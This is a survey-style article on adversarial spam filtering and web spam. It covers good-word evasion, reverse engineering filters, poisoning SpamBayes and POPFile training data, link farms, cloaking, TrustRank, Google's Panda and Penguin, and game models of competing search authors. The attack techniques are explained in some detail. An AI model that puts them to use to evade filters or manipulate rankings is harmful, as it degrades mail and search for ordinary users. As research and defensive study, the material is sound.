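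In a repeated game on Ling-Spam, the spammer and the filter took turns adapting. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes imitation of the current filter and added words to spam to get past the imitation. The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes every time, but its results kept alternating between two values. When the spammer adds the best "good" words, those the filter associates with legitimate mail, they become common in spam and the next filter stops treating them as good. The spammer then switches to other words, the first ones disappear from spam, and the filter after that treats them as good again, so the spammer goes back to them. Each new filter was trained only on the latest round's mail, which probably made the swings larger, since training on older spam as well would have kept examples of those words in spam.

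The other major assumption is that each side knows everything about the other, including the filter's probabilities for every word. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely but thought each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek called the assumption unrealistic and asked how much a spammer could learn by experiment.

### Reverse engineering the filter

Lowd and Meek named their problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can submit others to see how the filter labels them. The attacker tries to find a message that passes at close to the lowest possible cost, which may take much less information than recovering all the filter's weights. A type of filter is learnable within a factor k if the attacker can always find a passing message at most k times the lowest cost, by submitting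 a number of messages that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

For linear filters whose features can take any value, k can be as close to 1 as the attacker likes. These filters add up the evidence from each feature, so the lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The attacker can find that feature by varying one at a time and noting where the label changes.

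Words are harder because changing a single one may not be enough. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, note that finding the exact minimum number of changes is NP-hard here even for a linear filter. Lowd and Meek guarantee at most twice the minimum with a simple procedure. It starts with the accepted message and lists every way it differs from the spam the attacker wants to send. It then undoes any difference, or replaces any two with a single new one, if the message still passes afterward. The procedure stops when neither step works. If the message still had twice as many changes as necessary, some pair of them would achieve no more than one strong change could, so the procedure could still replace that pair.

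On the Hotmail filters, the attack worked almost as well with a list of 1,000 English words as with 23,000, so the attacker does not need to know most of the features the filter uses.

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, later extended the idea well beyond linear filters. They proved that if a defender can learn a type of classifier efficiently, an attacker who collects enough of its decisions can efficiently learn a copy of it. The attacker's task is in one way easier than the defender's, because the defender's own filter is a perfect solution to it, while there may be no filter of the chosen type that separates spam from legitimate mail perfectly. In tests on email from the energy company Enron, the copies were more accurate when both sides used a support vector machine than when both used naive Bayes, so a better learning method also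 helps the attacker. The result assumes that the attacker can see many decisions, which a mail provider can try to prevent.

### Poisoning the training mail

Retraining was the most effective defence in Lowd and Meek's good word experiments, but it lets spammers influence the filter without seeing any of its decisions. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues exploited retraining to attack SpamBayes, which had more than 700,000 downloads at the time. Their attacker could choose the body of an email but not its headers, and the filter always trained on the attacker's messages with the correct label, spam.

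The dictionary attack fills each message with as many different words as possible. After SpamBayes trains on 101 such messages as spam, a word that had appeared in 20 legitimate messages and no spam has also appeared in 101 spam messages. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000 (1%), a list of 90,000 words from Usenet caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and common misspellings that people use in email. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from the filter at this level of attack.

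The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because it counts messages rather than words. Nelson and colleagues pointed out that at 2% of messages, the Usenet version already contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other training mail combined. A limit on message length, or on the number of different words per message, would make the attack much harder.

They also tested a focused attack, which is meant to block one particular message. For instance, a contractor might send a client spam containing the names of rival companies and their products, so that the client's filter learns to block the rivals' bids. With 300 attack messages added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message could change its label in 60% of cases. The test used only 20 target messages.

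One defence tests each message before the filter learns from it. It trains small filters with and without the message and rejects the message if including it causes too many errors on other mail. This identified every dictionary attack message in the test and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the focused attack, because that attack affects only an email that has not arrived yet. A second defence reset SpamBayes's thresholds after each training. This stopped legitimate mail from being labelled as spam, but almost all real spam was labelled "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training mail.

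### Did spammers do this in practice?

People had been arguing about "Bayesian poisoning" for years by then, and often used the term for the good word attack as well. In February 2006 Graham-Cumming noticed that opinions followed commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, said that poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that spammers used such tricks very often but with little or no success.

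He reviewed the published experiments and separated attempts to get spam delivered from attempts to make the filter block legitimate mail. Only the second kind is clearly poisoning in the sense used here, and he found one experiment that tested it. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam, and the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

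Graham-Cumming then tried a new form of poisoning, designed to let spam through. He sent a filter spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. These words added to the total spam the filter had learned from, so each real spam word made up a smaller share of it and counted for less. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

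Five months later, Graham-Cumming and Guillion published an attack that was far more practical, at least against POPFile. They sent it three spam messages with the words "thanks", "next" and "end" repeated 1,000 times each. POPFile let all three through, and the user reclassified them as spam, as users are supposed to. POPFile then blocked a friendly note that thanked the recipient for an email and promised to look at it next week. Like their single-word attack, this one relied on POPFile counting every repetition of a word.

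All of this evidence came from laboratory tests. *Bayesian filters are the pits* (2006), a message to a mailing list on email authentication, claimed that real spammers were adding Sender Policy Framework (SPF) data to their own systems so that Bayesian filters would learn to associate it with spam, which would discourage legitimate senders from adopting SPF. SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The effect on filters is plausible, but the motive is harder to establish. Spammers would also have adopted SPF simply to pass SPF checks, and the filters would have learned the same association. So by 2008 there was good evidence that poisoning could work and that spammers were sending the kind of text that might cause it, but not that they had deliberately ruined anyone's filter.

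### Letting the filter move first

Later models treat spam filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which the filter commits to its weights first and the spammer reacts to them. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argued that this fits spam better than the alternatives. Preparing for the worst case is too pessimistic, because spammers want to make money rather than cause as many filter errors as possible. A Nash equilibrium assumes that the spammer knows nothing about the filter when choosing a move, whereas real spammers can test it. An equilibrium strategy can also perform poorly if there are several equilibria or if the other side does not follow its own equilibrium strategy.

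Brückner and Scheffer write D for the existing mail and D′(w) for the mail that senders would write in response to a filter with weights w. The senders choose D′(w) to minimise their loss from high spam scores plus a penalty that grows with the squared distance from D. Training sets w to minimise the filter's errors on D′(w) plus a penalty on large weights. This nests one optimisation problem inside another, and even the simplest problems of this kind are NP-hard in general. Brückner and Scheffer made theirs manageable by letting every feature take any value, including values no real message could have, such as 0.3 of a word.

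In one version of the game, the solution is a support vector machine with uneven margins. An ordinary support vector machine tries to keep both classes equally far from the boundary, but this one keeps spam further away than legitimate mail because spammers will alter their messages to evade the filter.

Dalvi and colleagues had simulated their spammer, but Brückner and Scheffer tested their filters on real mail sent after the training messages. They trained each filter on 400 messages drawn from the 4,000 oldest in a collection, then tested it on the rest in date order. On three of the four collections, each covering about three to seven years, the game-based filters generally did better than standard ones. On the fourth, which covered only about three months, they did little better, presumably because the spam had hardly changed.

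The best Stackelberg filter was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. It was significantly better than the earlier Nash version in 16 comparisons and significantly worse in 14. Most of the benefit therefore came from expecting senders to react, and little came from the order of moves. The advantage also shrank as the training set grew, which matters because large mail providers have far more than 400 messages.

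Li and Vorobeychik objected to allowing fractional words and built a Stackelberg model in which each word is either present or absent. They could solve it exactly for only dozens of features, so they proposed an approximation that works with any learning method and scales to thousands. The defender trains a filter, computes the best disguise for every spam message in the training set, adds the disguised messages to the set, and repeats until no new ones appear, usually after 5 to 20 rounds. This resembles Lowd and Meek's retraining, except that the defender carries out the attacks before any spammer does. The filter's final training loss is an upper limit on the lowest loss that any filter could achieve against the assumed attack. This guarantee no longer holds if real spammers find better disguises than the defender's program did.

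### When the people being classified are not spammers

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, applied the same order of moves to people who may deserve a good result. Their example is a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well, and starts to use the number of books in admissions. Parents can respond by filling the attic with books that nobody reads. The school, which the paper calls the Jury, publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). The applicant, or Contestant, then changes x to whichever y maximises

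f(y) − c(x, y),

where c(x, y) is the cost of the change. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so applicants will pay anything less than that.

The Jury has a simple answer if the costs are separable, which roughly means that each state has a cost that does not depend on how one got there. Suppose the school wants families who originally owned more than 50 books, and a book costs 0.1. A family can afford to add up to 19 books. If the school requires 70, it admits exactly the families it wants, though a family with 51 books has to buy 19 more to qualify. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard.

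Hardt and colleagues tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for rating places. Half were spam. In their model, a spammer's penalty for removing a link or telephone number was ten times the penalty for changing the number of words, since the spam is of little use without one. Their classifier beat a standard support vector machine even when spammers changed their reviews only a little and the assumed penalties were partly wrong. However, the researchers simulated the spammers' responses and called the exact penalties "rather arbitrary".

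*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, the study of models whose publication changes the data they are later applied to. Hardt and colleagues warned that even when a rule is kept secret, outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that secrecy can hurt the Jury. People then respond to their own guess about the rule, so a Jury that expects well-informed responses may prepare for the wrong ones.

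### When it helps to be unpredictable

A filter could also pick one of several classifiers at random for each message. Vorobeychik and Li studied two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of messages. If the defender uses the first with probability p, the best single copy of the filter that an attacker can train will be wrong on a share Δ × min(p, 1 − p) of messages. This error is largest when p is one half.

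Whether randomising between two classifiers is worthwhile depends on the attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for one message that gets past a chosen classifier. If the two classifiers disagree on a fraction Δ of messages, that message always works when the defender uses the chosen classifier, and works with probability 1 − Δ when the defender uses the other. The defender should then use each classifier half the time, even if one is less accurate. The attack still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, which is 95% if the classifiers disagree on a tenth of messages. Two accurate classifiers must agree on most messages, so randomising protects least when the classifiers are good. When Vorobeychik and Li trained two filters on separate halves of the features, the benefit of randomising faded as the training data grew and the filters became more alike.

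For indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of messages without being tailored to any of them, the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier. Vorobeychik and Li place most spam closer to indiscriminate attacks and spear phishing (fraudulent email written for a particular victim) closer to targeted ones.

Dritsoula and colleagues concluded instead that the defender must randomise. In their model, both sides move at the same time, and the attacker weighs the reward from each possible attack against the risk of detection. If the defender used a fixed threshold, the attacker would stay just below it, and the defender would then have a reason to lower it. In equilibrium, the defender therefore chooses at random among several thresholds on the attacker's reward, and the attacker imitates only the most rewarding forms of normal behaviour. Their attacker tailors each attack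 to the defence, so the result agrees better with Vorobeychik and Li's advice on targeted attacks than with their advice on bulk spam.

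## Keyword stuffing, link farms and the first web spam detectors (1995–2012)

Early search engines ranked web pages largely by how often they contained the words of a query, so authors could raise a page's ranking by doing little more than repeating those words. Many did, and the word "spamdexing", from "spamming" and "indexing", was in print by 1996. Unlike email spammers, who try to lower a message's spam score, web spammers try to raise a page's ranking score.

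In 2005, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina classified the spam techniques then in use in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, with help from experts at a major search engine company. They defined web spam as any deliberate action meant to give a page more relevance or importance than its true value justifies. Term spam raises a page's relevance to a query, while link spam raises its importance, meaning its general popularity regardless of the query. Hiding techniques conceal these tricks from visitors and the search company's staff.

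The definition is broad enough to cover most of the SEO industry, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote that most search engine optimisers did things the two researchers considered spam. A version of the paper was circulating by April 2004, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Web Spam (spamdexing) Taxonomy* (2004) asked whether adding a keyword to the company name in a page's title would count. Under a literal reading, it would count unless the keyword also helps readers. The definition depends on a page's "true value", which a search engine can't measure directly.

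### Term spam

Many early ranking formulas were versions of TF-IDF, which multiplies a term's frequency on the page by its rarity across all pages:

TFIDF(p, q) = Σ TF(t) × IDF(t), summed over every term t that occurs in both the page p and the query q.

In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, so its term frequency (TF) is 0.2. It occurs in 4 of the 40 documents in the collection, so its inverse document frequency (IDF) is 10, though many versions use a logarithm here. Multiplying the two, the word adds 2 to the page's score. The page's author has little control over how rare a word is in other documents, but can easily repeat it on the page. If "apple" made up 15 of the 30 words, it would add 5.

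This is keyword stuffing in its simplest form. Some spammers instead put whole dictionaries on a page so that it would match many queries. This worked best for rare words, because few other pages contained them. Others scattered their keywords through copied news articles, partly to evade software that detected simple repetition, or combined sentences from several sources.

Spammers also put keywords where engines gave words extra weight, such as in page titles. They overloaded the keyword list in a page's invisible header so heavily that by 2005 engines gave the list little weight or ignored it. Engines also counted a link's anchor text (the clickable words) toward the page it pointed to, so a spammer could add keywords to one page by putting them in links on another.

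A ranking formula can make repetition less profitable. BM25, which information retrieval researchers developed in the 1990s, does this by giving each further occurrence of a word less credit than the last:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(t) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L)], summed over the terms t of the query.

Here f(t) is the number of times the term occurs in document d, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetitions lose their value, and b, between 0 and 1, controls how much the formula corrects for length. With k₁ = 1.2 and no length correction (b = 0), a term's weight is multiplied by

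2.2 × f / (f + 1.2).

One occurrence of a term contributes 1.0 times the term's weight. Ten occurrences contribute about 1.96 times the weight, a hundred contribute about 2.17 times, and no number of occurrences can contribute more than 2.2 times. The POPFile spam filter did not limit how much a repeated word could contribute.

Keyword stuffing still raises a page's score under BM25, since ten mentions of a word score almost twice as much as one. But for a query of two equally weighted words, a page that mentions each of them once scores 2.0, and a page that repeats only one of them needs 13 occurrences to beat that. BM25 also corrects for page length, and with b = 0.75, a single mention on a page twice the average length contributes only 0.71. A spammer who pastes a dictionary into a page therefore reduces the contribution of every word on it.

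### Link spam

Search engines also began to judge pages by the links that other people made to them. PageRank, which Google used from its launch, treats a page as important if important pages link to it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write the score of page p as

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N,

where the sum covers every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. Each page divides most of its score equally among the pages it links to. The last term gives every page the same small score, even if no one links to it.

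Researchers at first considered PageRank highly resistant to spam, because a local change to the links has little effect on scores across the web. But every page gets some score just for existing, and a link farm exploits this by using links to pass the scores of many worthless pages to one target.

To keep the numbers readable, multiply all scores by N. A page with no incoming links then scores 0.15. If it links only to the target, it passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. With 100 such pages, the target scores 0.15 + 12.75 = 12.9, which is 86 times what it would score alone. If the target also links back to all 100 pages, they return most of what it gives them. Writing T for the target's score and F for the score of each farm page,

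F = 0.15 + 0.85 × T/100 and T = 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × F,

which gives T ≈ 46.5, or 310 times the score of the page alone. Nobody outside the farm has linked to any of these pages.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe one of the best possible link farms as one in which every farm page links to the target, the target links back, and no link leads out of the farm, because that would pass score to other sites. More elaborate structures don't help, so a spammer can do better only by adding pages or getting links from outside. Adding pages had become much cheaper by 2005 because domain and hosting prices had fallen.

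To get links from outside sites, spammers posted comments on blogs, guest books and wikis, or persuaded the editors of web directories to list their sites. They also bought expired domains that other sites still linked to. Some set up honey pots, which attracted links by offering something useful, such as copies of Unix documentation. These pages contained hidden links to the spam pages.

A rival method called HITS gives each page an authority score, based on which pages link to it, and a hub score, based on which pages it links to. The hub score made HITS easier to manipulate in one respect, because anyone can add links to famous sites. Some spammers copied entire web directories to get thousands of such links at once.

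### Hiding and cloaking

A page full of repeated keywords puts visitors off and is easy for a search company's staff to recognise. Spammers therefore hid keywords by writing them in the background colour, or hid links by attaching them to transparent images one pixel wide. Others redirected visitors to another page as soon as the first one loaded. Search engines could detect the simplest redirects in a page's code, but they missed redirects written as scripts because their crawlers (the programs that collect pages) did not run scripts.

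Cloaking sends the crawler one page and human visitors another. The server recognises a crawler by its network address or by the name it sends when requesting a page. Visitors never see the crawler's version, so the spammer doesn't need to keep its text readable. A crawler can use the name of an ordinary browser, but the server may still recognise its address.

Comparing two copies of a page can reveal cloaking, but honest pages also change between visits. Some sites also serve crawlers a version without menus and advertisements, which search engines may welcome because its content is easier to index. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006) noted that far fewer publications dealt with cloaking than with content or link spam.

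### TrustRank

Researchers who inspected samples of pages from 2002 and 2003 found that 6.9% and 8.1% were spam. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina thought it safe to estimate that 10% to 15% of the web's content was spam, though they warned that judges could differ on what counted. Search companies paid people to find spam and remove it from the index, which was slow and expensive. TrustRank was designed to use a small number of human judgements to assess many more pages.

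TrustRank relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to spam, although spam pages often link to good ones. It starts with pages that an expert has judged to be good and passes trust along their links. Trust weakens with each step, because distant pages are less certain to be good. TrustRank also divides a page's trust among its links, on the theory that someone who adds hundreds of links checks each one less carefully.

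PageRank already divides and weakens scores in this way, so Gyöngyi and colleagues only had to change its last term:

t(p) = α × Σ t(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) × d(p).

If there are S good seed pages, d(p) is 1/S for each of them and zero for every other page. Farm pages no longer get a baseline score, so the 100-page farm above has no trust unless an outside page links to it. If an outside page passes an amount x of trust to the target, the links back and forth within the farm raise this to about 3.6x, whether the farm has one page or 100. Buying more domains therefore stops helping, and the spammer has to get links from sites that already have some trust.

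The best seeds are pages from which trust can reach many others. Gyöngyi and colleagues found candidates by running PageRank with every link reversed. They used AltaVista's August 2003 index, which grouped several billion pages into 31 million sites, and kept the 25,000 highest-scoring sites. Many were spam copies of web directories, which scored well because they had so many outgoing links. Keeping only sites listed in a major directory left about 7,900. The researchers examined the top 1,250 by hand and accepted 178 as seeds, all run by a clearly identifiable body such as a government agency, a university or a company.

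To test the result, they ranked the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups with equal total PageRank. They drew 50 sites from each group and could classify 748 of the 1,000. Of the classified sites, 135 (18%) were spam. Because the sampling deliberately favoured prominent sites, the 18% is not an estimate for the whole web.

Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, which shows that a skilled spammer could obtain a high PageRank. Under TrustRank, the top five groups contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average, while most reputable sites kept their positions.

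TrustRank was better at identifying good prominent sites than at detecting bad obscure ones, so it was much less useful lower in its ranking. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links and therefore scored zero, whether good or bad. If a search engine had accepted only the top ten groups, 86% of the accepted sites in the sample would have been good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and it would have lost 45% of the good sites.

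A single careless link can also distort TrustRank's scores. In a seven-page example by Gyöngyi and colleagues, one of the two good seed pages linked to a spam page, which received a trust score of 0.13. That was slightly more than the 0.12 given to one good page, and another good page scored zero because no page linked to it.

The first author made all the manual judgements after watching professional spam hunters work, and the researchers acknowledged the risk of bias. They also tested TrustRank before spammers had any reason to adapt to it.

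### Learning to recognise spam pages

TrustRank uses only links. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues built a classifier that mainly uses the content of the page itself. They extended *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, in which Fetterly, Manasse and Najork had found warning signs of spam such as host names full of dashes and digits.

The researchers started with 105 million pages that Microsoft's MSN Search had collected in August 2004. They drew 17,168 English pages at random and labelled each by hand, finding 2,364 spam pages (13.8%). Because MSN Search already screened out some spam, the true share was probably higher. They then looked for measurable differences between spam and other pages:

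| Feature | Trick it can reveal | What the sample showed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the title | Stuffing the title | Titles of 24 words or more were more likely to be spam than not |
| Average word length | Running words together to match queries typed without spaces | Half the pages averaging 8 letters were spam |
| Compression ratio | Repeating text | 70% of pages with a ratio of at least 4.0 were spam |
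| Share of the 500 most common words that appear on the page | Dumping many words | Spam rose sharply when a page had 75% or more of them |
| Likelihood of the page's word sequences | Repeating text or choosing random words | Both unusually common and unusually rare sequences suggested spam |

The compression ratio is a page's original size divided by its size after compression. A compression program can replace a repeated passage with a short reference to the first copy, so a keyword-stuffed page shrinks more than a normal one.

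For the last feature, the researchers split each page into overlapping sequences of, for example, three words and looked up how common each sequence was in the whole collection. If a page has k sequences with probabilities P₁, …, Pₖ, its value is

−(1/k) × (log P₁ + … + log Pₖ).

Text made of random words gets a high value because its word sequences rarely appear elsewhere. The measure captures some of the word-order information that a bag of words discards.

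Compressibility was the best single feature, but a classifier that used it alone caught only 27.9% of the spam. Ntoulas and colleagues therefore combined these features with several others, including the share of words in links, the share of visible text, and 20 phrases such as "privacy policy". They trained a decision tree, which sorts pages through a series of yes-or-no questions. One branch classifies a page as legitimate if its five-word sequences are fairly common and it contains at most 62 of the 1,000 most popular words.

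They trained the tree on nine tenths of the labelled pages and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested every page. They also tried two ways of combining ten trees. Bagging trains each tree on a different random sample and combines their votes. Boosting trains each new tree with more weight on the pages that earlier trees got wrong.

| Classifier | Recall: share of spam caught | Precision: share of flagged pages that were spam | Legitimate pages wrongly flagged |
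|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 82.1% | 84.2% | 364 of 14,804 |
| Ten trees, bagging | 84.4% | 91.2% | 193 of 14,804 |
| Ten trees, boosting | 86.2% | 91.1% | 199 of 14,804 |

With boosting, the classifier wrongly flagged 1.3% of legitimate pages. About 54% of the 105 million pages were in English, so at the same error rate it would have flagged about 660,000 legitimate English pages in that collection alone. A search engine could reduce the harm by lowering the rank of flagged pages instead of removing them.

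These figures describe spam written before the classifier existed. Ntoulas and colleagues warned that spammers could easily fool some features, for example by adding common words to meaningless text, and they expected accuracy to decline as spammers adapted. They thought fooling every feature at once would be harder. They considered a detector good enough if it made successful spam more expensive to produce than genuine content.

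Web spammers now had to write text that ranked well enough and also got past a learned classifier, but tricks that improve a page's ranking tend to make it easier to classify as spam. Repeating a keyword raises a page's BM25 score but makes the page more compressible, and adding random words lets it match more queries but produces improbable word sequences.

### Panda and Penguin

In January 2011, Google said it had redesigned the "document-level classifier" it used against spam pages, making it better at finding repeated spammy words like those in automated blog comments (eWeek, *Google Answers Search Result Quality Complaints*). Google did not say how it had built the classifier. ITPro's *Google ups webspam fight* reports that Google's results contained less than half as much English-language spam as five years earlier, though the amount had risen slightly in the preceding months.

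The next month Google launched the change it later called Panda. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) said the change would lower the ranking of sites that copied content or offered little of use, and raise sites with original research, reporting and analysis. The change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries, at first only in the United States. Weintraub (2011), in *Google cuts its content farm subsidy*, described the targets as "content farms", a common name for sites that mass-produce cheap articles to attract search traffic. A shallow article by a human writer can have a normal title, ordinary word sequences and no repetition, so a keyword-stuffing detector could easily miss it.

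Google's evidence that Panda worked came from a browser extension that let people block sites from their search results. Panda had not used this data, yet it addressed 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites. This independent support is useful, but it covers only the most unpopular sites and doesn't show how many good ones lost traffic. When Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language users worldwide in April, it also began to use the blocking data in some cases, which made the data a less independent check on later versions. In August, Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) reported that Panda typically affected 6% to 9% of queries in the added languages.

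After Panda, Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) warned that poor pages in one part of a site could lower the ranking of the whole site, and suggested improving, merging, moving or removing them. It listed 23 questions for owners, such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card number, but Google kept the actual ranking signals secret so that people could not game them.

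Penguin, which Google announced on 24 April 2012, was aimed more directly at manipulation. In *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), Google said it would lower the ranking of sites that violated its existing guidelines, and named keyword stuffing and link schemes as examples of spam. One example page contained text that software had "spun", or reworded, until it was barely readable, along with links unrelated to that text. The change noticeably affected about 3.1% of queries in English and 5% in Polish, where spam was more common.

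Google had earlier talked about acting against "over-optimization", which worried people whose SEO was permitted. Search Engine Roundtable quotes Google's correction that the change was "targeted at webspam, not SEO". In the announcement, Google defended SEO that makes pages easier to find and use, taking a narrower view of spam than Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina did.

These percentages measure the share of queries whose results changed, not how much spam disappeared or how often Google demoted a legitimate site. Unlike Ntoulas and colleagues, Google didn't report precision or recall in its announcements. It added Panda to its main ranking systems in 2015 and Penguin in 2016. It still uses a much-altered PageRank, alongside newer spam detectors such as SpamBrain.

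## Ranking as a competition between authors (2015–2026)

Google aimed Panda and Penguin at poor or manipulative sites, but authors who follow the rules also rewrite their pages to rank higher. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) models these authors as players in a repeated game. A search engine ranks the pages for a query, authors unhappy with their positions revise their pages, and the engine ranks the new versions. Unlike in the spam-filter game, the authors play against one another, and the engine is a mediator whose ranking function determines which edits improve a page's rank.

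Kurland and Tennenholtz consider only legitimate, or "white hat", edits, which keep a page faithful to the original and preserve its quality. Even light keyword stuffing can meet these criteria, although Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's definition would often count it as spam. Kurland and Tennenholtz argue that legitimate edits can still do harm in the long run by removing useful information from the web.

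### The probability ranking principle

Most ranking methods are based on the probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977. Under this principle, a search engine sorts documents by the probability that they are relevant to the query. This order is the best possible for a fixed collection if all searchers value documents in the same way and one document's relevance doesn't depend on the others.

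Ben-Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2015), in *The Probability Ranking Principle is Not Optimal in Adversarial Retrieval Settings*, argued that the principle can fail once authors respond to the ranking. In an example from Kurland and Tennenholtz, a page covers a common topic, A, and another topic, B, that no other page covers. The page ranks low for A, so its author deletes the material on B to make the page more focused, and searchers can no longer find anything about B.

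*A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (2017), the longer version of the argument, models this as a game in which authors know how often people search for each topic and choose what to write about. Only the author of the top-ranked page gains anything, and that gain exactly equals the searcher's benefit.

Suppose two authors write about bicycles, and 70% of searches are about buying one and 30% about repairs. A page on one topic is worth 1 to a searcher who wants that topic. A page on both is worth 0.9 to either kind of searcher, because they have to pick out the relevant half. Under the principle, a page devoted to buying outranks a mixed page in every search about buying. The engine breaks ties at random.

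If both authors write only about buying, each comes first in half of those searches and earns 0.35. An author who switched to repairs would earn 0.30. One who covered both topics would lose every buying search to the rival and earn 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27. Neither author has a reason to change, so 30% of searchers find nothing. The total benefit is 0.70, but it would be 1.00 if each author covered a different topic.

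Now let the engine break the principle by ranking the mixed page above the buying page in a randomly chosen third of buying searches. The table shows what an author earns if the rival writes only about buying:

| Author's page | Under the principle | With the random swap |
|---|---|---|
| Buying only | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Repairs only | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.48 |

An author now does better by covering both topics. The rival's best response is to keep writing only about buying, which gives 0.47, compared with 0.45 for a second mixed page. The total benefit rises to 0.95. Some people searching for buying advice get a slightly worse page, but people searching for repairs now get a page on the subject. The new game also has an equilibrium in which both authors choose at random between the two kinds of page, and the total there is still about 0.91.

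Ben Basat and colleagues compare ranking functions by their price of anarchy, the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the bicycle example, the random swap lowers it from 1.43 to 1.10. The principle does better in simpler games. If two equally skilled authors can each cover only one topic, the principle's price of anarchy never exceeds 1.5, and no other ranking function can guarantee a lower figure for every mix of queries. The same holds if a mixed page is worth at most a third as much as a focused one.

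Differences in skill cause another problem. Suppose one author writes well about both topics and the other writes well only about the first. If the versatile author prefers the first topic and is even slightly better at it, the other author never ranks first and nobody covers the second topic. The price of anarchy can then approach 2. With two authors, choosing randomly between pages of similar quality guarantees a price of anarchy of at most 1.683.

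These results prove that the principle can fail, but they don't show how often it fails on the web. The model assumes that the engine can identify the relevant pages and that authors gain only when searchers do. Kurland and Tennenholtz say the second assumption is obviously false in practice.

A related worry is that authors will keep rewriting forever. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proves that, in its model, authors who keep making profitable changes under the principle eventually reach an equilibrium. This is only partly reassuring, since nobody writes about repairs at the equilibrium in the bicycle example. But Kurland and Tennenholtz cite another model, in which a system recommends a single item and following the principle may never lead to an equilibrium.

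### Students against students

This competition is hard to study on the live web, where pages, links and ranking functions all change at once. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues therefore organised one among 52 students on an information retrieval course (*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, 2017). They used 31 queries with commercial intent, such as "used car parts", and ran eight rounds for each. Almost every query had five competitors, and each student worked on three queries.

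The students wrote plain text of up to 150 words and earned course credit for ranking high. They started with an example of a relevant document. After each round they saw their rivals' documents and the ranking, but they never learned how the ranking function worked. The function was LambdaMART, which combines many decision trees. It used 25 features of the text, with some adjustments for the competition.

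Losers gradually imitated winners. Raifer and colleagues followed documents that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning. On features such as the share of query words they contained, these documents tended to move towards the winner's value, whether they started above or below it.

Raifer and colleagues also offered an explanation of why imitating the winner makes sense. Suppose an author believes that there is an ideal number of times to mention a keyword, and that the score falls steadily on either side of it. If a page with two mentions loses to a page with six, the ideal number must be more than two, so the easiest edit that might win is to increase the number of mentions slightly, towards the winner's six. The winner has no reason to change anything. Raifer and colleagues proved that this behaviour is an equilibrium in which all authors minimise their regret, meaning the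 most they could have gained by knowing the ranking function in advance. The real ranking function didn't have this simple shape, but the students couldn't have known that.

Imitation was regular enough to help predict results. When a previous loser won the next round, a model could often identify the new winner by how the documents had changed, without direct knowledge of the ranking function. It correctly labelled 87.8% of the previous losers' documents as winning or losing, compared with 75.3% for labelling every document a loser.

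The share of relevant documents fell over the eight rounds. Raifer and colleagues blamed SEO, but the rules probably contributed too. The researchers told students that their documents need not be relevant, and from the second round the ranking function favoured documents that differed from the relevant example. Some students responded by adding noise and irrelevant material. The evidence for imitation is stronger, because the rules discouraged copying by ranking duplicates last.

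Kurland and Tennenholtz cite a study of archived web pages that found possible signs of the same behaviour outside the classroom. They also warn that imitation could spread misinformation if authors copy a top-ranked page that contains false claims.

### When small edits reorder the results

If competing pages have similar scores, small edits can keep reordering the results, which searchers may find hard to trust. Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, studied which ranking functions are least sensitive to such edits. They represent a document as a list of feature values d and an edit as a change v to that list. A ranking function f is stable at level K for that edit if, for every document,

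|f(d + v) − f(d)| ≤ K × ‖v‖,
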